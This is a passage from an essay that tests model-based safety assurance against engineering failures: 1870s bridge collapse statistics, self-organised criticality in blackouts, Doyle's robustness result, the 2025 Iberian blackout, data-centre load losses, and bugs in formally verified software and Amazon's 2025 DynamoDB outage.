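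Downer uses the term "rational accidents" for failures in which everyone reasoned well from accepted knowledge that was wrong. A central example is the 1988 Aloha Airlines flight that lost a large piece of its fuselage roof. Many small fatigue cracks had joined up in a way that the design's safety features did not allow for.

Yet airliners are extraordinarily safe. Downer argues that this is because manufacturers change their designs slowly, fleets fly an enormous number of hours, and investigators trace each failure so that the industry can correct it on every similar aircraft. Each new aircraft is nearly the same as earlier ones, so their service record is good evidence about its safety. In Downer's view, nuclear reactors are too few and their designs too varied to provide such evidence, so claims about a reactor's safety rest on calculation alone.

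Grids fall somewhere between the two. Transformers and protective relays resemble aircraft, since thousands of similar ones have been in service for decades, but a whole grid does not. Ten thousand airliners flying eight hours a day accumulate 29 million hours a year, while a continental grid accumulates 8,760, and its owners keep rebuilding it. Planners who connect a new power station have to know beforehand how it will change the flows on hundreds of lines, and they have no fleet of identical grids to learn from. The grid as a whole therefore mostly can't become reliable in the way Downer describes. This supports the favourable reading, because planners must have used calculation to learn things that service experience could not have taught them. It also means that any very small figure for the chance of a continent-wide collapse is based on little operating experience.

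Engineers store many lessons from past failures in models, by correcting a rating or adding a double outage to the list of contingencies. The software then applies these lessons every few minutes, more dependably than human memory would. But a model improved after a failure is evidence for a cycle of failure and repair, which requires failures that people can survive and study. Some lessons, such as the need to protect power stations from cold weather, were also applied outside the models.

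Gradual change can also be dangerous. An article in American Scientist describes Sibly's research on four types of large metal bridge, each of which ended in a dramatic collapse, with the collapses roughly 30 years apart. Sibly studied failures caused by stretching an established design to fit new situations. The Boeing 737 MAX fits the same pattern. It was a revision of a 1960s airliner, and two of the planes crashed within five months because of new control software. Past experience remains relevant after a small change only if the change is small in the respects that matter, and engineers need some theory of the structure to know which respects those are.

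### The bridge statistics

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges as their historical example of theory making a technology safe. They report that 25 percent of 1870s bridges were lost within the decade, and that the rate later fell below 0.4 percent per decade. They cite David McCullough's history of the Brooklyn Bridge, *The Great Bridge*, for the older figure.

McCullough words it differently. His footnote, which Thingfinder's *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870's* (2020) reproduces, puts the collapses at about forty a year, "or about one out of every four built." This compares the number of bridges that fell during the decade with the number built during it. It doesn't mean that the bridges that fell were built in that decade. The bridge in the period's worst disaster, at Ashtabula, Ohio, in 1876, had been built eleven years earlier.

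Even the comparison looks doubtful, because if forty collapses a year were a quarter of the total, Americans were building only about 160 bridges a year. *Bridge Disasters in America*, an 1887 tract by the engineer Vose, gives the same forty collapses a year, based on at least 200 railroad bridges and 200 highway bridges in ten years. But Vose also mentions a single disreputable company that had put up hundreds of highway bridges, and larger firms that counted their output in miles. That much building is hard to fit into 1,600 bridges a decade. If Americans were building ten times as many, the share that collapsed would be 2.5 percent.

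The modern figure, from a 2014 study by Cook, is better supported. Wirkijowski and Moon (2020), in *Identifying Characteristics of Bridges Vulnerable to Hydraulic Hazards Using Bridge Failure Data*, report a later estimate by Cook and colleagues that floods and related hazards bring down 1.52 of every 10,000 bridges a year, or 0.15 percent per decade. Those hazards cause over half of reported failures, so the rate for all causes should be below about 0.3 percent per decade. This is a share of all standing bridges, while McCullough's figure is a ratio of collapses to new construction, so the sixtyfold improvement implied by dividing one by the other is meaningless. Bridges surely became much safer, but these two figures can't establish by how much.

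The bridge failures of the 1870s seem to have had causes other than missing theory. Invention & Technology's *The Golden Age Of The Iron Bridge* dates the first successful all-metal truss bridge, designed on scientific principles, to 1841. Vose, writing much closer to the events, blamed dishonest builders, ignorant officials and worthless inspection. The builders of a bridge at Groveland, Massachusetts, guaranteed that each span would carry 165 tons. That load would have strained the iron to 50,000 pounds per square inch, though its safe limit was 15,000. In 1881 a span gave way under a single team and a little snow. Railroads also kept buying heavier trains. According to Utne Reader's *“Good Enough” Bridges Aren’t Good Enough*, a sound bridge could become inadequate within about a decade.

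So the example supports model-based assurance, though for a different reason than Dalrymple and colleagues give. Vose thought "five minutes of honest arithmetic" would have been enough to condemn such a bridge on the day it was finished. He wanted an independent engineer to check the calculations for every bridge before it was built and then inspect the finished bridge, a role that resembles a verifier's.

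Vose also concluded that arithmetic could show a bridge was unsafe but could not prove one sound. A bridge at Tariffville, Connecticut, fell because its iron rods began to deform permanently at 19,000 pounds per square inch, while traffic could put 22,000 on them. Good iron would have held to at least 25,000, so anyone who used the standard value would have passed the rods. Like the wrong line rating, that value would have been an incorrect input to the calculation, and Vose says that no ordinary inspection would have found the defect in the iron. Vose also attributed at least half of the most disastrous railroad bridge failures to defective floors, which derailed locomotives broke through because builders had "proportioned for a train on and not off the rails."

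Modern collapses support this. Water causes most of them, especially through scour, in which the current washes away the riverbed around a bridge's foundations. Others result from overloading or from collisions, such as the container ship strike that brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in 2024. Few bridges now fall because an engineer miscalculated the strength of a sound structure under its intended load, so calculation seems to have largely eliminated the failures it covers.

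Engineers assess scour too, and the accuracy of their assessments can be checked. Wirkijowski and Moon matched 125 bridges that water had damaged or destroyed in three US states from 1992 onwards with the last safety rating each had received. The table compares those ratings with the 2018 ratings of all bridges over water in the same states.

| Last scour rating | Share of failed bridges | Approximate share of all bridges over water |
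|---|---|---|
| Scour critical (foundations unstable) | 18% | 10% |
| Stable, with scour within limits | 27% | 35% |
| Not evaluated | 26% | 0% |
| Protected by countermeasures | 4% | 5% |
| Stable, with scour above the footing | 25% | 50% |

The ratings have some predictive value. Bridges with the best rating were roughly a quarter as likely to fail as those with the worst, which is a modest difference for a safety assessment. About a quarter of the failed bridges had never been assessed, and another quarter had received the best rating. Wirkijowski and Moon offer two explanations for the failures among the best-rated bridges: the floods were more extreme than the assessments allowed for, or the assessments understated the danger. They also find that the ratings identified vulnerable bridges better in later years, once the states had completed more of the assessments. The 2018 comparison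 probably exaggerates the early neglect, because many bridges went unassessed in the 1990s.

Cook and colleagues also found that changes in design specifications and maintenance rules had no significant effect on bridge failure rates in their data, and that bridges from one construction era were no more likely to fail than those from another. These findings fit badly with the idea that steadily improving theory explains reliability.

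### Does safety get spent on heavier loads?

Dobson and colleagues observe that large blackouts often involve rare or unexpected events because designers and operators have already dealt with the likely ones. Any competent management would produce this pattern, which is enough to explain why investigators keep finding unmodelled conditions. The theory of self-organised criticality goes further, implying that a better model may not reduce large failures at all.

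The standard illustration is a sandpile. Grains fall on it one at a time, and the slope steepens until it begins to slide. Small and huge slides both carry sand away, so the pile stays near the steepest slope it can hold, and the sizes of the slides follow a power law. In a grid, growing demand and pressure to use equipment fully correspond to the falling grains. Owners let the load rise when blackouts are rare and pay for upgrades when they become frequent, so the grid settles near the point at which cascades can just sustain themselves.

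Dobson and colleagues describe that point with a branching process, in which each failure causes $\lambda$ further failures on average. Below $\lambda = 1$ every cascade eventually dies out. The number of failures follows a power law up to a size of roughly

$$r_0 = \frac{1}{\lambda - 1 - \ln\lambda},$$

beyond which the probability falls off exponentially. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the cutoff is about five failures. At 0.9 it is 187, and at 0.99 it is nearly 20,000. A grid can therefore look comfortably stable, with every small disturbance dying away, while a modest increase in loading moves the cutoff from a nuisance to a catastrophe.

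If the theory is right, the favourable reading is wrong to credit the models with the grid's reliability. A better model lets operators carry more power at the same level of risk, and economics and public tolerance determine that level. In simulations that include this slow adjustment, Dobson and colleagues found that an upgrade that reduced blackouts at first could eventually lead to more large ones.

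Evidence from real grids is suggestive at best. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, examined 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. They found power-law tails and a weak long-term memory, which they measured by how fast the rescaled range of accumulated blackout sizes grows as the time window lengthens. If blackouts were unrelated, the range would grow by a factor of about 5.5 between windows of 100 and 3,000 days. It grew by a factor of nearly eight, and a simulated sandpile gave a very similar curve. Leaving out the blackouts triggered by weather, about half of the total, made little difference. They concede that there are "no unequivocal determining criteria" for self-organized criticality.

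A second piece of evidence is Hines and colleagues' finding that large blackouts did not become rarer despite better control-room tools. Later experience looks similar. In IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark* (2013), Jeff Dagle, an engineer who had helped investigate the 2003 blackout, said that state estimation had commonly taken 15 minutes but now took under five in many places. But operators were also placing more demands on the system, and Dagle found it hard to know whether the grid had become more reliable. The decade or so after 2007, when US electricity demand hardly grew, might provide a sharper test. With no extra load to offset the improvements, large blackouts should have become rarer, but the change in reporting rules around the same time makes that hard to check.

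*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* offers a rival explanation that fits some of the data better, deriving the heavy tail from the sizes of cities. It argues that resemblance to a sandpile doesn't reveal a mechanism. A branching process at its critical point gives a tail exponent $k$ of 0.5 and therefore an infinite average, but the better fits to the tail contradict this. A branching process would also produce many small steps, whereas nearly 98 percent of blackouts in simulations of the German grid at moderate loading involved a single separation of the network. If city sizes explain the tail, upgrades would not backfire, but they would achieve little. Reducing the loading of the lines from 90 to 70 percent of their emergency limits would directly lower the frequency of very large blackouts by only about 30 percent, assuming the city-size exponent of 1.37 used in the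 paper's simulations.

### Does good design create its own weak points?

In 1999, Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle, a control engineer, proposed a different origin for heavy tails, which they called highly optimised tolerance. In their account, heavy tails come from design rather than from drift towards a critical point. A designer with a limited budget protects a system against the disturbances that seem likely, which leaves it fragile to the others.

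In their simplest model, hazard $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, the designer spends $r_i$ on protection against it, and the loss when it occurs is $1/r_i$. The designer minimises the expected loss $\sum p_i/r_i$ with the total of the $r_i$ fixed. The best choice makes each $r_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$, so the loss from a hazard is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p_i}$. The rarest hazards cause the largest losses because the designer correctly spends the least on them. Other rules relating spending to loss change the exponent but not this pattern.

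Suppose a grid's designers expect 100 lightning faults and one deep freeze in a century, and have 11 units to spend on protection. If the loss from each event is 1 divided by the amount spent protecting against it, the best split is 10 units on lightning and 1 on cold. Each lightning fault then causes a loss of 0.1 and each freeze a loss of 1, for an expected total of 11. An even split would lose 18.4, so optimising cuts the expected loss by 40 percent. But if the designers' model is wrong and freezes turn out to be as common as lightning faults, the optimised grid loses 110, about three times as much as the 36 lost by the evenly protected one.

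The Texas blackouts of February 2021, which included the worst day on NERC's severity index, look like a case of this. Owners of power stations in hot regions often leave boilers and turbines unenclosed, which helps them shed heat in summer, the expected hazard, but makes them more vulnerable to winter ice, the neglected one. However, a freeze had already forced blackouts in Texas in 2011, and planners did little in response. They were not optimising very well, so ordinary neglect explains part of the damage.

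Both theories predict that blackout sizes follow a power law, so size data can't show which is right. If grids are self-organising, though, margins should shrink again after an upgrade as load grows. If designers are over-optimising, the largest failures should come from hazards to which planners had assigned a low probability. Testing the second prediction requires records of what planners expected before each failure, because almost any cause can look neglected in hindsight.

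### Optimal for the model, with no margin for error

Two decades earlier, Doyle had proved a related result about a standard method for designing automatic controllers. The engineer writes down a linear model of the system, describes the random disturbances and sensor noise, and chooses how to weigh performance against control effort. The method then gives the best possible controller for that model. Engineers already knew that if such a controller could measure every variable exactly, the system would remain stable despite large errors in the model, such as actuators half as strong as assumed or many times stronger. Doyle's 1978 paper, *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, showed that there is no similar guarantee when the controller has to estimate the variables from noisy measurements, though many had hoped for one.

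The proof is a counterexample with only two variables. Let $m$ be the real strength of the actuator divided by its strength in the model, so that $m = 1$ means the model is right. Let $f$ measure how aggressively the optimal controller reacts, and $d$ how strongly its estimator responds to new measurements. The system can be stable only if

$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

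When $f$ and $d$ are both 10, the actuator can be at most 1 percent stronger than the model assumes, and when both are 100, at most 0.01 percent. The engineer can raise both numbers without limit by demanding tighter control and assuming larger disturbances, and the margin shrinks towards zero as they rise. The controller remains provably stable and optimal in the model throughout.

An optimal controller can still be robust under Doyle's theorem, and an engineer can calculate the margin of a particular design and reject it if the margin is too small. The theorem helped launch the field of robust control, which provides methods for proving stability across a whole set of models. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for the same thing when they recommend a conservative world model. So the theorem counts much more against guarantees based on a single best estimate, the kind of estimate control rooms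 usually use, than against guarantees that cover a set of possibilities. Guarantees of the second kind can still fail if the real system lies outside the set.

No blackout directly tests the theorem, because grid operators do not use a single optimal controller to run a continent's grid. The nearest evidence is the August 1996 cascade in western North America, which Dobson and colleagues say disconnected 7.5 million customers. Instruments recorded power swings that grew until the grid broke apart. When engineers simulated the same events with the standard models of the time, the swings died away. The grid was close to instability, so errors in how the models represented generators and customer demand were enough to make the simulation show a recovery instead of a collapse.

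## When grids and computer networks failed, was the model wrong or was it not used?

A blackout counts against model-based assurance only if operators were relying on the model and it failed to show the danger. The 1996 cascade in western North America counts, because the standard models of the time showed the power swings dying away. Other blackouts don't count, because nobody ran the calculation or because it used an outdated description of the grid.

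Each failure falls into one of three categories. The operators' own model was *not used* if it would have given a warning had they run it on time with the data they had. This includes cases where they ran it too late. The model had *wrong inputs* if it would have given a warning with correct data but not with the data they had. The danger was *out of scope* if the model would have given no warning even with correct data.

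In the three-line grid, the wrong rating is an input error, and the loss of two lines on shared towers is outside the model's scope. If the load rises to 220 MW while the contingency analysis is offline, the model is not being used, so nobody learns that losing one line would put 110 MW on each of the other two.

Wrong inputs are a more serious problem for a guarantee than a failure to use the model. Dangers outside the model's scope are the most serious, because operators can run the model perfectly and still miss them.

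### Earlier blackouts

In August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, without its operators noticing. The grid model was also not in use for most of the afternoon, because the regional coordinator's state estimator was out of action. The US–Canadian task force that investigated found that the grid had become unable to withstand its next likely loss and that the operators didn't know.

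In November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass, without calculating whether the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion. The continental grid split into three and about 15 million households lost power. The failure was mainly another case of a model not being used, though E.ON also had the wrong limit for a line it shared with a neighbouring operator.

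In September 2011, the loss of one 500-kilovolt line in Arizona led to a blackout for 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. US investigators found that operators and planners had largely left neighbouring grids and lower-voltage lines out of their studies. Power then overloaded the lower-voltage lines, so the studies mostly did not cover the danger. One utility's contingency analysis did show one of the overloads beforehand, but its operator was not watching the display.

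Brazil's blackout of August 2023 is a clearer case of wrong inputs. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes how inaccurate models of solar and wind plants left the Brazilian operator unaware of the risk. A faulty relay disconnected a single 500-kilovolt line, and the resulting cascade cut power to about 30 million people.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

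The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on a mild spring day. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that both lost all demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, reports that the last customers got their power back after about 17 hours.

After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, chaired by two people from unaffected grids. The panel published its final report in March 2026. The accompanying briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes a combination of causes and calls this the first European blackout in which the cascade spread through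 high voltage instead of overloaded lines.

Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing useful work. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage nearby. Transmission lines always produce reactive power but consume more of it when they are heavily loaded, so voltage tends to rise when they are lightly loaded.

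Spain relied on its conventional power stations to adjust how much reactive power they absorbed as the voltage changed. Wind and solar farms had to run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated. At a power factor of 0.98, a farm absorbs about 0.2 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) for every megawatt. If its output falls by 500 MW, the grid loses about 100 Mvar of absorption and the voltage rises, even if it was already too high. EPRI notes that almost every other grid with a large share of renewables has stopped requiring a fixed power factor, some as much as 20 years ago.

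The disturbance on the Spanish grid on 28 April 2025 began with oscillations, in which power and voltage swing up and down every few seconds. One started at 12:03 and lasted almost five minutes. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, traces it to a probable control fault at a solar plant in Badajoz province. A second, slower oscillation followed at 12:19, in which the peninsula's grid oscillated against central Europe's.

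Operators responded with a protocol they had agreed on with their French counterparts. They reconnected lines to tie the grid together more tightly, reduced exports, and set the direct-current link with France to a constant flow. The oscillations died away, but the voltage rose because the reconnected lines produced more reactive power and the lower exports left lines less heavily loaded. The voltage stayed within the permitted range.

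Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors while the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. By 12:32, only about 58 percent of the country's reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest. Red Eléctrica had asked a gas plant in Andalusia to start up and help control the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid then collapsed in less than 90 seconds.

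| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; many small ones reduce output or disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
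| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish grid collapses |

The three groups of disconnections removed 2,010 MW, and smaller losses brought the total to about 2,500 MW by 12:33:18. Continental Europe keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the missing power alone should have been manageable. But the plants had also been absorbing reactive power, and those in Granada were absorbing 165 Mvar when they disconnected. Without them the voltage rose, and protective relays disconnected other plants in response.

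Spain and Portugal both had defence plans, which automatically disconnect some customers to save the rest. These plans respond to falling frequency, the usual sign that generation is too low, and they could not stop this collapse. According to Red Eléctrica's report, disconnecting customers also raises the voltage, so the plans made the existing high-voltage problem worse. By then, the grid probably could not have been saved.

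The panel identified ineffective voltage control as the key problem. Some early commentary had blamed a shortage of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. But UKERC quotes the final report as concluding that even much higher inertia would not have kept the grid synchronized with the rest of Europe.

### What had Spain's safety checks covered?

According to Power Peak Digest, the regional coordination centre had found no N-1 violations during operational planning. Red Eléctrica (2026) emphasises this in defending its conduct, saying in its response to the final report that every analysis showed the system meeting all the security criteria in the regulations. But these results count against model-based assurance, since operators were using a model and it gave the wrong answer.

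One reason was that Red Eléctrica's daily calculations always assumed that generators met their legal obligations to control voltage (Red Eléctrica, 2025), but several did not. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's finding that several conventional units matched their required reactive power in less than 75 percent of samples, and that Red Eléctrica did not monitor these deviations in real time.

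Even full compliance might not have justified assuming that generators would respond throughout the hour, because the law did not require them to. A Spanish generator met the requirement if its reactive power was right for 75 percent of each hour, so it could be wrong for 15 minutes and still comply. The cascade took 27 seconds from the first large disconnection to the collapse. ENTSO-E also notes that the rules did not specify how generators should behave during fast changes and set no financial penalty for missing the target.

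The assumption mattered more than usual on 28 April because so few generators were available to control voltage. A unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, then concluded from security assessments in the morning that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI says this left fewer large voltage-controlling units online than at any other time recorded in 2025. The model influenced this decision, which removed some of the margin that could have covered the model's errors.

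Later simulations support the view that generator behaviour was decisive. According to Red Eléctrica, panel members from outside the company found that the blackout would not have happened if the underperforming units had absorbed more reactive power. The inputs therefore seem to have been wrong, but an ordinary contingency analysis would probably not have given a warning even with correct figures for the generators.

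Just before the first large disconnection, which was in Granada, the voltage on the transmission side of the plants' transformer was 417.9 kilovolts. Red Eléctrica puts it at 424 kilovolts afterwards. The Spanish limit was 435 kilovolts, so a check that predicted both voltages exactly would still have passed. The relay that disconnected the plants was responding to the voltage on the other side of the transformer.

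Adjusting a transformer's ratio takes time. A transformer might be set to give a normal voltage inside a plant when the grid is at 390 kilovolts. If the grid then rises quickly to 418, the plant's internal voltage will be about 7 percent too high until the setting changes, even though the grid is well within limits. Red Eléctrica infers that something like this happened in Granada. Albustami and Taha explain that standard real-time contingency analysis compares steady voltages on the transmission grid with their limits, and does not account for relay thresholds inside plants or their collector networks. The analysis therefore did not cover the mechanism that spread the cascade.

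Spain's voltage limits were also a poor guide to safety. Neighbouring countries generally keep their 400-kilovolt grids below 420 kilovolts, while Spain allowed 435. Spanish rules required generators to withstand 440 kilovolts for an hour, only 5 kilovolts above the normal operating limit. Even that small margin was not reliable, because many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

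Out-of-date checks may also have contributed to the failure. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, mostly of reactors and lines. It notes that control-room analysis tools typically run every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can outpace them. The reports EPRI reviewed, which did not include the final one, did not document which tools Red Eléctrica had in its control room, how they performed, or which combinations of lines the day-ahead study had covered. Without those details, it's hard to say how much of the failure a prompt recalculation could have prevented.

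### Was it really an N-12 event?

Red Eléctrica argues that the failure went far beyond anything a grid has to withstand. In its 2025 report, it numbers the successive problems up to N-12, and in its 2026 statement it says that incorrect disconnections alone amounted to at least N-9. This would be a strong defence if a dozen independent failures had coincided, because no operator checks the loss of every set of twelve components.

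But many of these failures were not independent. According to Red Eléctrica's own account, each disconnection raised the voltage and so caused others. If one plant disconnects and eight more follow as a result, the grid has suffered one initial failure and a cascade. Operators apply the N-1 criterion to prevent such cascades. Counting the resulting disconnections as separate contingencies makes any cascade look like a very unlikely coincidence.

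The count includes some problems that existed before the Granada disconnection, such as the oscillations and the poor voltage control by conventional plants. Losing 355 MW would probably not have brought down the grid on a normal day. The loss was ordinary, but the grid was apparently much weaker than its operators' model indicated.

### Could a better model have caught it?

Albustami and Taha built a check for this kind of cascade. For each event on a list, it calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the next second, including the effect of controls that can act in that time, and predicts which plants will disconnect. They tested it on a simulated grid of 2,000 junctions, in a condition resembling that of Spain's grid before the blackout. A fall in renewable output made the simulated grid collapse, and the check had flagged that event beforehand.

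It had also flagged 45 of the other 73 events on the list, so it rated nearly two-thirds of the list as dangerous. Operators could not have treated this as a forecast of one particular failure, but it would have been a clear sign that the grid was in a bad state. The warning would have been useful because switching the renewable plants to active voltage control prevented any of them from disconnecting in the simulation.

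The method needs detailed data. On four other test grids, it could certify that 110 of 185 events would cause no further disconnections if operators had live measurements of the voltage at the relays. The number fell to 61 if they had to calculate that voltage from the plant's power and its transformer setting, and to zero if they knew the setting but not the power. The method didn't produce false assurances when information was missing.

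These results favour model-based assurance in one respect, because the physics was well understood and engineers could include the missing mechanism in a model. However, Albustami and Taha designed the method after investigators had explained the blackout, and they tested it against simulations of the same models, not against measurements from a real grid. The method also checks only the events on its list, as ordinary contingency analysis does.

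Albustami and Taha ask whether the blackout was a "black swan", a rare event that seems obvious only in hindsight, or a "gray rhino", a visible threat that people neglect. They conclude that the exact sequence of events was hard to predict but the mechanism was not. Earlier events support this conclusion. EPRI reports that on 22 April voltages in the south-west rose rapidly above 440 kilovolts, disconnecting some customers' equipment. Shortly after 11:00 on the morning of the blackout, two railway transformers in Zaragoza province disconnected while the transmission voltage was within limits.

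Red Eléctrica calls the railway disconnections a prelude to what could happen later at other substations, but the same report says that nothing by noon could have "remotely predicted" the blackout. Operators may not have been able to foresee the blackout, but they had seen equipment disconnect at a voltage that was acceptable under their criteria. This was evidence that the model was incomplete, and nobody used it to correct the model in time.

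### Who disputes the causes?

Large sums may depend on who was responsible, so most of the parties have an interest in how others classify the failure. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a US non-profit, but Iberdrola and Endesa funded its review. Both companies own power stations in Spain and have reason to prefer an explanation that centres on the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. The review disclaims any conclusion about blame, but most of its observations concern Red Eléctrica's planning, tools and operating practices.

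Strategic Energy's *“The blackout could have been prevented,” states the latest aelėc report* (2025) says that consultants commissioned by aelėc, the Spanish utilities' association, blamed insufficient capacity to absorb reactive power and poor management by Red Eléctrica. Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, reports that the government's inquiry found both planning failures and premature disconnections by generators. Red Eléctrica blames the generators, and the European panel declined to assign liability.

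The dispute has little effect on the classification, because in both accounts the operator's analysis wrongly showed the grid to be secure. If Red Eléctrica is right, its model contained false assumptions about generators, and if the utilities are right, the operator's planning process approved a grid with too little voltage control. The classification would change if Red Eléctrica had ignored one of its own requirements. EPRI raises this possibility, noting that the operator's published network plan called for a minimum number of conventional generators at all times and that it is unclear whether enough were running.

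Missing data are a further problem. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why some generators disconnected, because their owners said they had no fault records. The panel also warned that its sequence of events might omit some disconnections. According to a commentary at Science Media Centre España, the exact role of the oscillations is unclear. These uncertainties leave room for disagreement about what started the overvoltage cascade, but they cast little doubt that the cascade occurred.

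The final report recommends that operators allow for rapid voltage changes in their planning and keep enough fast-acting reactive power in reserve, according to Enlit World. North Macedonia had a similar blackout in May 2025, a few weeks after Spain and Portugal, when high voltage at night triggered the protection on grid transformers. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that another ENTSO-E panel had confirmed overvoltage as the cause. This kind of failure is therefore not unique to Spain, though the cause alone does not show whether North Macedonia's operators had run a check that missed the risk.

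### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Models can be wrong about demand as well as generation. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia led data centres to drop about 1,500 MW of demand. Power Magazine describes six faults, each of which the grid's protection cleared correctly within 66 milliseconds. The data centres' own equipment switched them to backup power because the voltage dipped; the utility did not disconnect any of them.

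Most of the lost demand, about 1,260 MW, disconnected only at the third dip and stayed off for hours. NERC attributed this to automatic reclosing, which kept re-energising the faulty line, combined with data-centre equipment that counts disturbances and switches to backup power after several in quick succession. A planner could therefore have tested the equipment's response to one dip, found that it stayed connected, and still missed most of the loss.

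The grid survived, though its frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 hertz, and took four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators brought it back down by removing capacitor banks, which produce reactive power. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* says that operators had not anticipated the event, because planners have historically prepared for large losses of generation and not for simultaneous losses of demand on this scale. The event was therefore an out-of-scope danger, although it happened to do little harm.

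The loss of data-centre demand in February 2025, which NERC put at 1,800 MW, happened in the same region. PJM, which operates the grid there, gives about 1,500 MW for both events and has since reported a larger event. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early.

After the first two events, NERC (2025) suggested that grid owners should require models of how large loads respond to disturbances before connecting those loads. It also said it still needed to understand exactly how every facility would respond. NERC's *Incident Review* of the 2024 event warned planners to expect such losses even during faults that the grid clears normally. So engineers had found the gap in the model by then but lacked the information to fill it, and demand from large loads was growing quickly.

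With the data centres, as with the Spanish and Brazilian blackouts, the missing information concerned the settings and control software of equipment that belonged to someone else. The science of power grids is well known, which is partly why Dalrymple picked them as a test case. But the behaviour of a modern grid increasingly depends on choices made by manufacturers and customers, which an operator cannot derive from physics.

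### Verified software and its surroundings

Software offers a purer test of model-based assurance, because programmers can prove theorems about the code itself. They start with a mathematical specification of what a program should do, then prove that the code meets it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. This process, called formal verification, is much closer than contingency analysis to the kind of verifier that guaranteed safe AI would need.

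Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each coordinates several computers so that they behave consistently even when messages arrive late or, in some cases, machines crash. The researchers reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results.

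None of the bugs was in the part the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the network, the disk and the operating system. The proofs assumed this layer behaved in ways it didn't. In one case, a server that crashed while saving a copy of its state could lose data. Three more were in the specifications, which failed to require something users would want. The other two were in the verification tools.

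Under the classification used for blackouts, the 14 bugs in the connecting code and the specifications are cases where a model was used but didn't cover the danger. The two tool bugs are closer to cases where the model wasn't used, since a faulty verifier can report success without completing the proof. These figures don't give a failure rate for verified software, because the three systems were prototypes and the researchers were deliberately looking for weak points.

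The study also contains good evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, although such errors are common even in mature unverified distributed systems. The proofs held for what they covered, and the remaining bugs clustered in a small amount of code at the boundary between the verified and unverified parts. The researchers could therefore build a toolkit to test that boundary, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Knowing what a proof assumes makes it easier to decide where to test.

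Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud computing provider, has used related methods for over a decade. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how the company's engineers wrote mathematical models of their designs and had a program search the possible sequences of events for errors. In DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on, the search found a flaw that could lose data. Extensive testing and review had missed the flaw, and the shortest sequence that exposed it had 35 steps.

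On 19 and 20 October 2025, DynamoDB became unreachable in Amazon's Northern Virginia region for almost three hours, and problems with dependent services continued for most of the following day. According to Amazon's published account, the outage originated in the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entry in the internet's address system. One program writes plans that list the current addresses, and several identical workers apply them. Before applying a plan, each worker checks that the plan is newer than the one in place.

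One worker made this check and then stalled. Meanwhile, another worker applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The stalled worker resumed, relied on its outdated check, and replaced the new plan with its old one. The cleanup then deleted that old plan because of its age, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. The inconsistent records also stopped the automation from repairing the damage, so engineers had to repair it themselves.

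Model checkers are good at finding this kind of error. It requires only two workers, a cleanup step and an unlucky delay, and a system that small lets a computer search every ordering of events. Amazon's account of the outage does not mention a formal model of the address automation. If there was none, the method was not used. If there was one and it assumed that a worker would always act soon after checking, the model's inputs were wrong. The public evidence does not settle which of these happened.

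In either case, the earlier work on DynamoDB's internal design gave no protection against the outage, because it addressed whether the database would keep data consistent, not whether customers could find the database. A customer who had heard that Amazon checked DynamoDB with formal methods could easily have believed the checks covered more than they did.

### Counting the cases

| Failure | Best classification | Main reason for doubt |
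|---|---|---|
| Western North America, 1996 | Wrong inputs | Some of the errors may have been missing behaviour, not wrong values |
| Northeastern North America, 2003 | Not used | Little |
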